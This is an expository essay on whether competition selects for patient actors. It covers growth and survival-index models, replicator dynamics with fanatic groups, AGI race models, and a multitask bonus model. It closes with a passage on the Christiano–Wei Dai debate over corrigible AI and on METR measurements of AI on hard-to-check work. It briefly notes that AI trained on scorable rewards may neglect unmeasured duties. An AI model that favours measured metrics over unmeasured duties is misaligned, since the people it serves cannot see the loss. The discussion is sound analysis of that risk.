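With logarithmic utility, the discount factor alone determines the retained share. For other actors, the share also depends on their aversion to uneven spending. This aversion, *γ*, is defined so that doubling spending divides the value of one more pound by 2^*γ*. Logarithmic utility has *γ* = 1, so doubling spending halves the value of the extra pound. At *γ* = 4, the extra pound is worth a sixteenth as much, and the actor would much prefer to spend similar amounts every year.

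Ramsey derived the condition that connects this with growth. A pound that the actor invests grows at the rate of return *r*, while the actor discounts whatever the pound will buy at the rate *ρ*. Postponing a little more spending therefore looks attractive until the value of an extra pound falls by *r* − *ρ* each year. That value falls *γ* times as fast as spending rises, so

growth of spending = (*r* − *ρ*) / *γ*.

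When *γ* is constant and the actor lives off its investments, its wealth also grows at this rate, and it spends the rest of the return. At a return of 5 per cent, a more patient actor can easily fall behind a less patient one.

| | More patient actor | Less patient actor |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 1% | 2% |
| Aversion to uneven spending | 4 | 1 |
| Growth of wealth and spending | 1% a year | 3% a year |
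| Wealth spent each year | 4% | 2% |

The more patient actor spends twice as large a fraction of its wealth as the less patient one. A return of 5 per cent would make it much richer later, and because it dislikes being poor now and rich later, it brings some of the later spending forward. If the two start with equal wealth, the less patient actor spends more from about year 35, and after a century it is more than seven times as rich as the other.

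This ranking depends on the return. At a return of 2 per cent, the less patient actor does not grow, while the more patient one grows by 0.25 per cent a year. The two grow equally fast at a return of about 2.3 per cent. When both have the same aversion, the more patient one grows faster at every rate of return, and this is the case where Christiano's claim about investors holds without qualification.

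Some altruists would do well on both counts. Christiano judges a world with twice as many happy people to be twice as good, so he values each additional million happy people equally. If an actor with such values could always buy more happy lives at the same price, its aversion would be close to zero. As long as it could postpone its aim and the return exceeded its discount rate, it would reinvest nearly everything and grow at almost 5 per cent a year. An actor that wanted as many statues of itself as possible would save in the same way.

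### Beliefs and the survival index

The investors so far all expect the right return. Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied a market in which some investors are wrong about how fast the economy will grow, and in which investors may also differ in patience and in aversion. He combined the three traits into a survival index and proved that an investor survives in the long run if and only if no one else's index is lower. Muraviev (2011), in *Market selection with learning and catching up with the Joneses*, derived a more general index, and for investors who do not learn or compare themselves with others it reduces to

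survival index = *ρ* + *γg* + ½(*e*/*σ*)²,

where *g* is the long-run growth rate of the economy, *e* is the error in the investor's belief about growth, and *σ* is the volatility of growth.

The first two terms follow from Ramsey's condition. An actor's spending keeps pace with the economy when (*r* − *ρ*)/*γ* equals *g*, which requires a return of *ρ* + *γg*. As actors who need only a low return accumulate capital, the return falls and the others drop behind. If the economy grows at 2 per cent, the more patient actor in the table needs a return of 9 per cent and the less patient one needs 4 per cent, so the less patient actor ends up with almost everything. If the economy doesn't grow, they need 1 and 2 per cent respectively, and the more patient actor wins.

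Blume and Easley report the general result behind that reversal. When total resources stay within fixed bounds, only patience and accurate beliefs affect survival, and aversion does not. They add that in a growing economy aversion matters even without risk, which makes its usual name, risk aversion, misleading here. This supports Christiano's claim over the very longest periods. If growth eventually stops because resources are finite, patience determines which of the actors with equally accurate beliefs survive. While growth lasts, a difference in aversion can outweigh a difference in patience.

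The result changes again if investors' satisfaction depends on how their spending compares with the general standard of living, a case Muraviev considers. If *b* measures the strength of the comparison, an investor with aversion *γ* behaves as if its aversion were *γ* + (1 − *γ*)*b*. For the more patient actor in the table, a comparison of strength 1 lowers the effective aversion from 4 to 1. This actor then has the lower index at any rate of growth, because it wants its spending to rise as fast as everyone else's and saves accordingly.

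The last term of the index measures the harm an investor suffers from being wrong. If volatility is 4 per cent and an investor misjudges the growth rate by half a percentage point, the term is about 0.8 percentage points, so the mistake does as much harm as a discount rate 0.8 points higher. Suppose this investor has a discount rate of 1 per cent and competes with an accurate investor whose rate is 3 per cent, and both have an aversion of 1. Without the growth term, which is the same for both, their indices are 1.8 and 3 per cent. The mistaken investor has the lower index and wins. If the two start with equal spending, the mistaken investor accounts for 90 per cent of their combined spending after about 180 years.

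Yan found that this can happen even when preferences differ only slightly. Among investors with identical preferences, those with wrong beliefs eventually disappear, but extremely slowly in his calibrations. Majumdar (2026), in *Physical Extinction and Long-Run Pricing under Time-Varying Beliefs*, shows that errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If an investor is too optimistic in some periods and too pessimistic in others, the squared errors add up. The investor's share of consumption vanishes if this sum grows without limit, and otherwise settles at some positive level.

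All this assumes that investors can bet on every possible outcome. Blume and Easley construct a market with a single asset, where two traders have the same discount factor and the same risk aversion. The asset doubles whatever they invest, but one trader expects it to triple. The optimist therefore saves more, and the accurate trader's share of their joint wealth falls from a half at the first date to 2.5 per cent at the tenth. Competition in this market selects for saving, even though the extra saving is due to a mistake. With a wider range of securities, the accurate trader could bet against the optimist and would win.

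### Patient fanatics

Even where patience leads to growth, patient people may want terrible things. Crawford (2024) makes this objection to Christiano in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, a paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. Crawford counts anyone who cares strongly about the future as a longtermist and notes that this includes religious fundamentalists, Nazis, Maoists and ethnic supremacists.

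Crawford models the competition with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory. If *x*ᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population, *f*ᵢ the rate at which the group spreads, and *f̄* the average rate across the whole population, then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

A group gains share when it spreads faster than the average. Its rate of spread can include recruitment and political influence as well as saving, so the model applies to more than investors, but whoever uses the model has to supply the rates.

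Crawford's first run has two groups: well-meaning longtermists, who start at 1 per cent of the population, and short-termists, who make up the rest. Crawford writes that if the longtermists' growth rate is higher by 0.1 a year, they reach 5 per cent within seven years. By the equation, it takes about 16.5 years (ln 5.2/0.1), because the ratio between the groups has to rise from 1:99 to 5:95, a factor of 5.2. Crawford's figures for an advantage of 0.5, which are 10 per cent after five years and 60 per cent after ten, agree with the equation. The error affects only the speed, and the longtermists still take over eventually.

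A second run adds fanatics, who start with a 0.2 per cent share and spread at a rate of 1.8, compared with 1.5 for the well-meaning longtermists and 1 for the short-termists. Solving the equation with these values gives the following shares.

| Time | Well-meaning longtermists | Fanatics | Short-termists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5.4 | 11.4% | 11.4% | 77.2% |
| 8.4 | 20.1% | 49.9% | 30.0% |
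| 20 | 1.2% | 98.8% | under 0.01% |

For about the first eight years, the well-meaning group seems to be succeeding. Its share grows twentyfold, while the short-termists lose more than two thirds of theirs. An observer would have good evidence that far-sighted people were winning, but little sign of which far-sighted group would prevail. The well-meaning group's share then declines because the fanatics have raised the average rate of spread above 1.5.

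Crawford chose the rate of 1.8, so the run only shows that such an outcome is possible. Crawford concedes that a fanatical group is unlikely to spread faster than well-meaning people for ever, but thinks it equally unlikely that well-meaning people would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In a further run, ten fanatical groups take turns at a rate of 2 and drop to 0.8 in between. At every moment one of them is spreading faster than the well-meaning group, which stays at 1.5. The well-meaning group can still come to outnumber them, because long-run growth depends on the average rate, and each fanatical group averages only 0.92 over a full cycle.

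Nobody knows what the real averages would be. Crawford mentions that simple doctrines and strong loyalty help fanatics to recruit in frightening times, as the Nazis did in the 1930s, and that fanatics are readier to seize power by force. On the other side, well-meaning longtermists may understand the world better and find it easier to compromise with allies. (Crawford also suspects that they would hesitate before drastic action.)

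Yan's index suggests that better understanding may be a smaller advantage than it seems, because the index penalises only errors about economic growth. A movement that judges its investments well can hold any beliefs about God, race or the destiny of nations without losing wealth.

Christiano did not claim that selection improves anyone's values, so his optimism about the future also depended on an estimate of what people already want for the long term. He guessed that successful bargaining over humanity's long-term preferences would produce a world perhaps ten times worse by his standards than one shaped by his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. He said his impressions came mostly from academics and intellectuals. If he is wrong about people's preferences, selection for patience will not correct them, because it does not favour good long-term goals over bad ones.

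In the logarithmic example, suppose that well-meaning people own four fifths of the 1 per cent of wealth that patient actors start with, fanatics own the remaining fifth, and both groups have a discount factor of 0.99. After 111 years, patient actors hold half of all wealth, with the well-meaning group owning 40 per cent of the total and the fanatics 10 per cent. The ratio between the two groups stays at four to one however long the competition lasts. If the fanatics' discount factor is instead 0.995, they overtake the well-meaning group after about 275 years because they are more patient.

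## Near-term tests that patient actors can fail

The best argument that competition favours short horizons is that saving makes an actor powerful only if the actor lasts long enough to use what it has saved. A company that can't pay its staff in March never sees the return its research would have brought in ten years, and a state that loses a war this summer gets little from the schools it built for the next generation.

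The danger also builds up over time. Suppose a project takes twenty years to pay off, and each year its owner has a 5 per cent chance of running out of money. The owner has only a 36 per cent chance of lasting until the payoff, while a rival with the same annual risk and a two-year project has a 90 per cent chance. A rival that cares only about the next test can also put all its resources into passing it.

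These figures depend on payoff delay, however, and an actor's discount rate does not fix the delay of its strategy.

### A floor on wealth

Suppose strategy A returns 5 per cent a year, while strategy B loses 10 per cent a year for three years and then gains 20 per cent a year. Starting with one unit of wealth, an actor using A has 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 units after ten years, and one using B has 0.9³ × 1.2⁷ ≈ 2.61. B overtakes A about halfway through the seventh year. But suppose an actor has to leave the competition if its wealth falls below 0.8, because creditors close it down or a neighbour conquers it. The actor using B has 0.81 units after two years and 0.73 after three, so it has to leave before its gains begin.

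The actors that survive the floor by using A may well be more patient than the ones that B ruins. Without the floor, an actor that planned to spend everything in year ten would prefer B to A at any discount rate, because the rate reduces both sums by the same factor. At 8 per cent, B's 2.61 units are worth 1.21 today and A's 1.63 are worth only 0.75. An actor with this discount rate that values every unit of spending equally would choose B if it could, and would rather spend its money at once than hold A. Only an actor with a discount rate below 5 per cent has any reason to hold A for ten years.

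A patient actor that knows about the floor can also plan for it.

| Plan | Lowest wealth | Wealth after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| B throughout | 0.73 | None, because the actor fails in year three |
| One sixth in A as a reserve, the rest in B | 0.80 | 2.45 |
| A for two years, then B | 0.80 | 2.00 |

The reserve leaves the actor with about 6 per cent less than B would have earned without a floor. Insurance can reduce this loss if the bad start is only a risk. If one in ten users of B falls to 0.73 and the others do well, each of the ten can contribute 0.007 units to a fund that lifts the unlucky one back to 0.8. This fails if a slump hits all ten at once.

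Poorer actors can put less of their wealth in B. An actor that starts exactly at the floor would fall below it with any loss, so it can put only a third of its wealth in B and must keep the rest in A. It still nearly doubles its wealth in ten years. Without a safe strategy like A, it can't use B at all, however patient it is.

Impatience can also lead an actor to fail the test. One that invests only in A but spends 8 per cent of its wealth each year falls below 0.8 in the seventh year. The floor therefore removes actors that wait without the means to do so, as well as actors that spend too much. (If outside backers decide who passes, by withdrawing money after a poor year for example, the outcome also depends on what they can measure.)

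### Races for a lasting prize

Reserves are less useful in a race where the winner takes nearly everything. A patient actor then has to move quickly, and may have more reason to than an impatient one. Suppose the prize pays one unit a year for ever. It is worth 100 units to an actor with a discount rate of 1 per cent and 10 units to an actor with a rate of 10 per cent. If an extra effort costs 5 units today and raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it is worth 20 units to the patient actor and 2 to the impatient one, so only the patient actor makes the effort.

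*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that unsafe AGI could cause a catastrophe, according to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the authors work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival.

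In the model, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed as more firms enter, which makes the race faster and more dangerous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win.

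Some invented figures make this easier to follow. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to a firm and a catastrophe costs it 500, whoever causes it. If the firm stays out, its rivals race anyway and the chance of catastrophe is 30 per cent. If it enters, that chance rises to 32 per cent, and if no catastrophe happens the firm has a one in four chance of winning. Then

value of staying out = −0.30 × 500 = −150,

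value of entering = 0.68 × 0.25 × 100 − 0.32 × 500 = −143.

The firm enters, although it would be better off if nobody raced. If the prize and the loss lie equally far ahead, a less patient firm might value both at half as much. It gets −75 from staying out and −71.5 from entering, so it enters too.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the choice between speed and safety by the number of firms, their resources and the payoff from AGI. Neither their abstract nor the Harris School's account gives impatience as a cause. The model is static and each firm decides once, so a discount rate could matter by making it less valuable to reach AGI later, but not by tempting firms to take early profits.

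In a related model the discount rate cancels out exactly. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study two firms that keep developing a technology until they choose to stop. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits for good, and this risk disappears once both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the leading firm goes no further than the point where, with the two firms level,

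proportional gain in profit from further development = risk of disaster from further development.

Suppose another year of development would raise all later profits by 6 per cent but carry a 4 per cent risk of losing them. The firm continues whether it values those profits at ten years' income or a hundred, because a lower discount rate increases the possible gain and the possible loss in the same proportion. The point where a monopolist would stop doesn't depend on the discount rate either. Competition can push firms beyond that point because a firm has more reason to continue when its profits depend on being ahead.

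Fudenberg and Koh begin with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. These remarks are weak evidence of what either company would do, but they are what one would expect from people who race without being short-sighted. The Harris School adds that firms may support common rules to relieve the pressure to keep up with rivals, so a firm that calls for regulation may not be acting out of public spirit.

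### How much of the hurry is impatience?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the causes of the pressure to hurry. In Gan's model, AI labs choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of every lab. Delay usually lowers the danger because it gives safety research more time to produce results. A lab therefore accepts another month of delay if this reduces the danger by more than a certain hurdle. Gan measures the hurdle in percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk added up over the whole period.

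With *N* labs, a monthly discount rate *r*, and a prize that makes up a share *π* of the labs' combined future value, the hurdle is

*r* + (*N* − 1)*r* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*,

where *κ* measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning. Gan's example has three labs, a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, *π* = 0.5 and *κ* = 0.075.

| Reason not to wait another month | Formula | Contribution to the hurdle |
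|---|---|---|
| The lab's payoff comes later | *r* | 0.25% |
| The lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50% |
| A rival may win the prize | *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* | 7.5% |

If the labs were perfectly patient, *r* would be zero and the hurdle would fall from about 8.3 to 7.5 per cent. In Gan's calculations, labs put 11 per cent of their computing power into capability research when the hurdle is 5 per cent and 50 per cent when it is 8.3, so perfectly patient labs would put in a share somewhere between the two. At Gan's original discount rate, a common rule that served the labs' joint interest would set the share at 0.06 per cent, because no lab could then gain on the others.

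The 7.5 per cent comes from Gan's assumption that racing labs devote half of their computing power to capability research, not from a measurement of real competition. Gan chose *κ* to produce that split, so the contest accounts for whatever discounting doesn't explain. The calculation is more useful for showing how impatient the labs would have to be without a contest. To produce the same hurdle, *r* would have to be 2.75 per cent a month, or 33 per cent a year, which is eleven times the rate Gan assumes.

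Patience can still make restraint easier. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a steady speed. If the more advanced firm goes above it, both firms face a risk of disaster that continues even if development pauses. The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as the threshold. If the risk grows with the distance above the threshold, greater patience makes pacing possible under a wider range of conditions. This is because patient firms give more weight to the larger risks that come later in a race.

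A patient firm may still have to race if its rival does. In one example, there are two equilibria, one where both firms race and one where both pace themselves. In either, neither firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. If its rival keeps racing, a leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit by slowing down, compared with 0.3448 by racing. That small difference is enough to keep both firms racing, even though each would do better if both paced themselves.

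So longer horizons are no substitute for a rule that binds all the competitors. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and committed to safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model it doesn't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up as before.

### Hesitation and recklessness

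Patient actors may not race as hard as others, despite the claim that they do. People who care about the far future have more to lose from a catastrophe, so they may hesitate while others press ahead, as Crawford suspects.

In the invented race above, entering adds 17 units of expected prize and 2 percentage points of risk. A firm therefore enters if it values the loss from a catastrophe at less than 17/0.02 = 850 units. Someone who cares about the next million years might value it at 2,000 and stay out, leaving the prize to rivals who care less. Even a short hesitation can make a lab much less likely to win. With Gan's value of *κ*, a lab level with two rivals has a one in three chance of winning, which drops to about 17 per cent if it falls a year behind them.

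But an actor that cares about the next million years may also have more to gain from winning. If it values winning at 300 rather than 100, it enters as long as it counts a catastrophe as a loss of less than 2,550. Whether it hesitates depends on how it compares a rival's victory with a catastrophe. People who would be fairly content with a rival's victory have good reason to hold back, while a fanatic who thinks it would be nearly as bad as extinction has little reason to, even if equally patient. This kind of race can therefore favour fanatics over more tolerant people without favouring impatience.

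Cautious actors may also choose to match the reckless ones. In *Competitively irresponsible*, Polborn (2025) analyses players who compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. In equilibrium they all choose the same level of activity, even if they value the prize differently, and whether a given level can be an equilibrium depends only on the most reckless player. So one reckless player can make everyone behave dangerously without gaining an advantage over the others. Polborn also finds that adding players makes them less reckless, whereas in the later model with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda, adding firms increases the danger. The effect of adding competitors evidently depends on details of the race that the two models treat differently.

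*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about caution. It describes safety testing as something that uses up time and computing power, and argues that actors in a race between the United States and China undervalue waiting because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. A government that feared for its survival over the next century could reason this way as easily as one worried about next year.

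Recklessness could help an actor win the kind of irreversible victory that Christiano treated as an exception in *Why might the future be good?*, but most reckless behaviour doesn't lead to one, and much of it ruins the actor. Suppose careful actors grow by 5 per cent a year and reckless ones by 7 per cent, but 3 in 100 reckless actors lose everything each year. As a group, the reckless actors grow by only 3.8 per cent a year (1.07 × 0.97 ≈ 1.038), so they fall behind the careful ones.

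If the 3 per cent is instead the risk of a catastrophe that destroys everybody, it falls equally on careful and reckless actors, and the reckless ones keep gaining share for as long as the world survives. Recklessness is therefore an advantage mainly when others bear much of the risk.

### When competition does favour short horizons

Impatience itself helps an actor only if it leads the actor to do something useful that a patient actor in the same position would refuse to do. This can happen if a prize comes soon and lasts, while the harm comes later and falls on everyone. Suppose an actor in the invented race would lose 2,000 in the catastrophe, thirty years after the winner receives the prize. At a discount rate of 1 per cent, this loss is worth about 1,480 today, which is above the limit of 850, so the actor stays out. For an otherwise identical actor with a rate of 10 per cent, it is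 worth about 115, so that actor enters and has a chance of winning. The advantage disappears if patient actors can bind their rivals to a common rule, or if they fear a rival's victory enough to enter anyway.

Patience also brings less advantage when actors face a high chance of removal regardless of what they do. In the earlier example with logarithmic utility, the patient actor's wealth grew about 4.2 per cent a year relative to the impatient actor's. If each actor has a 30 per cent chance of removal every year, it lasts a little over three years on average, and in that time the patient actor's relative wealth grows by only about 15 per cent. The advantage has little time to compound unless the patient actor's successors inherit both its wealth and its patience.

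Frequent removal of actors also favours quick strategies. Suppose each actor uses either A or B, and there is no floor on wealth. Whenever an actor disappears, a newcomer with one unit of wealth replaces it and uses the same strategy. The table gives the long-run average wealth of actors using each strategy.

| Chance of removal each year | Average wealth with A | Average wealth with B |
|---|---|---|
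| 20% | 1.25 | 2.31 |
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.08 |

At 30 per cent, too few users of B survive to reach the good years. A patient actor that knew this, and cared about its successors' wealth, would choose A. Impatience gives an actor an advantage if its patient rivals underestimate the danger or have rules that commit them to slow projects. For example, a political movement that expects the police to seize its funds within two years should spend them on founding branches now, however patient its leaders are. If the leaders don't foresee the seizure, impatient ones may still spend the funds in time, while patient ones may keep saving and lose the money.

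## Measurable goals when an actor uses its own resources

A charity that depends on donors benefits from having results to show them, while an actor that lives off its own wealth doesn't have to convince anyone to fund it. Measurement can still help such an actor by showing sooner which of its efforts are working, and an AI system can try thousands of methods and score each one. But an actor can get much better at reaching its goal without becoming any richer.

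### Attainment and growth

Attainment is how much of its final goal an actor achieves, and growth is the increase in its resources. A collector who wants as many stamps as possible has a goal that is easy to measure. Suppose the collector owns 100 units of wealth, earns 5 per cent a year and spends 3 units a year on stamps, so wealth grows by 2 per cent. If an AI system learns to find the same stamps at half the price, the collector gets twice as many stamps for the same money, but wealth still grows by 2 per cent.

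Growth changes only if the collector reacts by spending a different amount. A collector who is content with the old number of stamps now spends 1.5 units a year, and their wealth grows by 3.5 per cent. One who buys many more stamps because they are cheaper might spend 5 units, and their wealth would stop growing. With logarithmic utility the two tendencies cancel out, and the collector spends the same fraction of wealth as before. So better measurement of a final goal can raise growth, lower it or leave it unchanged.

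Suppose a philanthropist, unlike the collector, wants people to become wiser. Nobody can score attempts at this, so an AI system has little to learn from. But the philanthropist can ask it to make money, which is easy to count, and leave the hard judgement until it is time to spend. If both invest everything at 5 per cent for fifty years, each ends up with about 11.5 times as much as at the start. The philanthropist may then waste nine tenths of the money on things that make nobody wiser, while the collector wastes none. The philanthropist therefore achieves much less of the goal, but this loss happens once, at the end, and doesn't reduce the philanthropist's share of resources before then. The waste may also be smaller after fifty years if somebody has found a better way to study wisdom by then.

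A comment on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on whether people could match any strategy that an AI with other goals might use to gain long-run influence, contains an objection to this reply. In it, Lukas Finnveden listed reasons why some goals might make influence easier to gather. Two of them were that AI systems are easier to build for goals that are easy to check, and that institutions are too. This is more of a problem for the philanthropist who tells an AI system to make people wiser than for the one who tells it to make money, provided that whatever the actor accumulates is easy to check.

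### A bonus for the measured task

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) presents a standard economic model of jobs that are only partly easy to check. A worker divides effort between several tasks for an employer who sees only imperfect measures of the results. Economists already knew that a bonus based on a poor measure exposes the worker to luck, which is a reason to keep it small. Holmström and Milgrom added that if work on one task makes work on another more tiring, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the unmeasured one. The employer may then do better with a flat salary, even if it can measure one of the tasks perfectly.

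Here is a small version with invented numbers. A manager looks after a family's fortune and spends *m* hours a week on investment returns, which the family can measure, and *s* hours on the security of the assets, which it can't. The family pays a bonus of *b* for each hour's worth of returns. The manager chooses *m* and *s* to make this as large as possible:

*bm* − ½(*m* + *s* − 10)² − ¼(*m* − *s*)².

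The first squared term means the manager likes to work about ten hours a week, and the second means the manager dislikes neglecting either task. The solution is *m* = 5 + ¾*b* and *s* = 5 − ¼*b*. An hour on returns is worth 4 units to the family, and an hour on security is worth 20.

| Bonus | Hours on returns | Hours on security | Value to the family before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 120 |
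| 2 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 116 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 112 |

With the largest bonus, the manager works two hours more than with no bonus, but the family is worse off. The family sees returns rise by 60 per cent but has no figure for what it has lost.

The best bonus falls as the unmeasured task, security, becomes more valuable. It is 4 − *v*/3, where *v* is the value of an hour on security, if we count the manager's effort as a loss and treat the bonus as a transfer that a lower salary can offset. The family should pay the full 4 units if security is worthless, 2 if *v* = 6, and nothing if *v* = 12. At *v* = 20 the best bonus is negative, so the family would gain by charging the manager for time spent on returns.

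Holmström and Milgrom's model also suggests splitting the job as a remedy. If one person handles returns for a bonus and another handles security for a salary, the bonus no longer pulls anyone away from security. This works only if people will do some work without a bonus, as the manager does here, and the family can hire someone who is good at security.

An obedient AI would not neglect security to earn a bonus, but it may be far more skilled at raising returns than at protecting assets, because developers train AI systems partly by rewarding answers that they can score. The family would then see much the same pattern as in the table. Splitting the job between two copies of the system would not help, because both would have the same weakness.

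### Security, trust and control

The philanthropist's plan to make money first therefore has a weakness, because several of the things that let an actor keep and use money are harder to count than the money itself.

Five years without a serious break-in can be weak evidence that a fortune is well defended. Suppose its owner thinks the defences are equally likely to be strong, with a 1 per cent chance of a serious break-in each year, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance. Strong defences would prevent any serious break-in for five years 95 per cent of the time, and weak ones 59 per cent of the time. Five years without one should therefore raise the owner's probability that the defences are strong from 50 per cent to only about 62 per cent.

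Trust is hard to check for a similar reason, since a loyal partner and one waiting for a better moment to cheat behave alike for years. An owner with formal control of a company can also have little actual control if the managers decide what the owner hears. Even investment returns can mislead, because a fund that sells insurance against rare disasters reports steady profits until a disaster happens.

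All this makes accumulation harder for the collector as well as the philanthropist. The collector can't buy stamps with money that thieves or disloyal managers have taken, and being good at counting stamps doesn't help in judging a bodyguard, so the collector has no advantage here. An actor whose final goal is a large number on an account statement might be satisfied with wealth that exists only on paper, but it would still lose a contest that required real wealth. Among actors that use their own resources, competition should therefore favour those who judge security, trust and control well, whatever their final goals.

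A checkable final goal has one advantage when an actor entrusts its money to others for a long time, because misuse is easier to detect. If the trustees of a fund for collecting stamps buy racehorses, anyone can see that they have broken its rules. The trustees of a fund for promoting human wisdom can pay for conferences they happen to enjoy and argue that each one serves the fund's purpose. Suppose the stamp fund loses 0.5 per cent of its wealth each year to its trustees' own purposes and the wisdom fund loses 2 per cent. If the funds are otherwise alike, the stamp fund will have a little over twice as much money after fifty years.

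Christiano raised a similar possibility for whole societies. If big groups of people work much more effectively towards some kinds of goals, he wrote, a society might end up optimising "generalizations of short-term metrics". He added the word "generalizations" because an exclusive focus on short-term metrics can correct itself over the very long run. The problem would not correct itself if people pursued a measurable goal patiently. Christiano considered this a real problem but a smaller one than AI alignment, since he thought institutions were much less able than individuals to defend their own agendas.

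### The dispute over "short-term preferences"

In the comments on the same post, Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about alignment, debated whether an AI system could gather resources for someone who can't judge what those resources are worth. Christiano wanted AI systems to be corrigible, meaning open to correction by the people they serve, and he described such systems as acting on their users' short-term preferences. Dai argued that such a system would go along with its users' mistakes and so lose to rivals that planned for long-term goals with superhuman skill.

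Christiano replied that by a short-term preference he meant something more like "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want", not an instruction to start a car company. Flexible influence is power that its owner can later use for any purpose.

Dai then quoted Christiano's earlier essays, in which an AI learns that its user wants to arrange an appointment for Tuesday or fix a particular bug. It seemed to Dai that a vague term let Christiano, probably unintentionally, rely on very narrow requests when he argued that his AI would be safe and on much broader ones when he argued that it could compete. This matters here because narrow requests are easier to check. A user can see on Tuesday whether the appointment is in the diary, but someone who asks for flexible influence may not know for decades whether the AI has obtained it.

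Christiano replied that the designs with narrow requests were steps in training, and that he did not intend them to exceed the abilities of the person or system overseeing them. The AI that people used, he said, would learn from an even smarter AI, whose valuations of resources would reflect everything unaligned AIs knew about the subject. He also said that by "preferences" he usually meant what people would want on reflection, rather than what they say when asked.

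Another commenter, Issa Rice, was still confused and listed six ways in which a preference can be short or long.

| What varies | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The preference is about the near future | It is about the distant future |
| What the AI evaluates | The next action | The future as a whole, measured against a goal |
| Reflection | What the person wants now | What the person would want after much more thought |
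| Search | The AI looks at few options and misses interesting consequences | The AI finds them |
| What the AI aims at | Whatever the user wants, under that description | The particular things that the user wants |
| Checking | The user can understand the AI's reasons unaided | The user can only evaluate them by some procedure, with AI help |

Rice wasn't sure that the fifth distinction was separate from the second or third. Dai proposed dividing the last one because understanding a plan is different from taking part in a procedure that scores it, and people can have more or less AI help with either.

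Christiano answered that "short" referred only to time and to evaluating the next action, and implied nothing about reflection, search or checking. Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, asked why time should be included at all, because an AI that ignored the distant future might conclude that people want to eat sweets, since they like the taste and refuse mainly for long-term reasons. Christiano explained that he meant preferences about what happens soon, and that people rank those outcomes partly by what will follow later. He was usually thinking of preferences about control, knowledge and acquiring resources.

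On this reading, someone who wants to keep control of a company this year for the sake of the next century has a short-term preference, so "short-term" doesn't describe that person's discount rate. This answers much of the objection about wording, although Christiano conceded that in one essay he had used "narrow" for what they were now calling "short-term".

Dai also objected that users may be unable to recognise the value of a strategic location, a reputation or a technology with a long lead time. A person playing chess against a superhuman program may know that the program is taking better positions, yet have no way to respond except to hand every move to a program of their own. Christiano thought that if a user expected rivals' resources to prove more useful, the user's AI would do better by gathering those instead.

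That works if the AI can tell which resources will prove useful. Chess programs learned to judge positions from the results of millions of complete games. Nobody can test the value of an alliance or a reputation that many times, so Christiano's answer depends on how good AI systems become at judgements for which they get little feedback.

### AI performance on work that is hard to check

The most detailed recent evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It measures their ability by time horizon. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public systems now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about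 every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, AI systems usually match or beat skilled people who tried the same tasks.

METR also set tasks that call for judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers graded the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that METR rated systems "clearly below the bar" a year ago and now rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". It also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, so either a design can pass the bar without being useful or the two findings conflict. In another task, AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

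Newsroom America attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, a way of training AI systems by rewarding success. Developers can apply it easily to coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The first of these obstacles concerns measurability, and the second concerns payoff delay.

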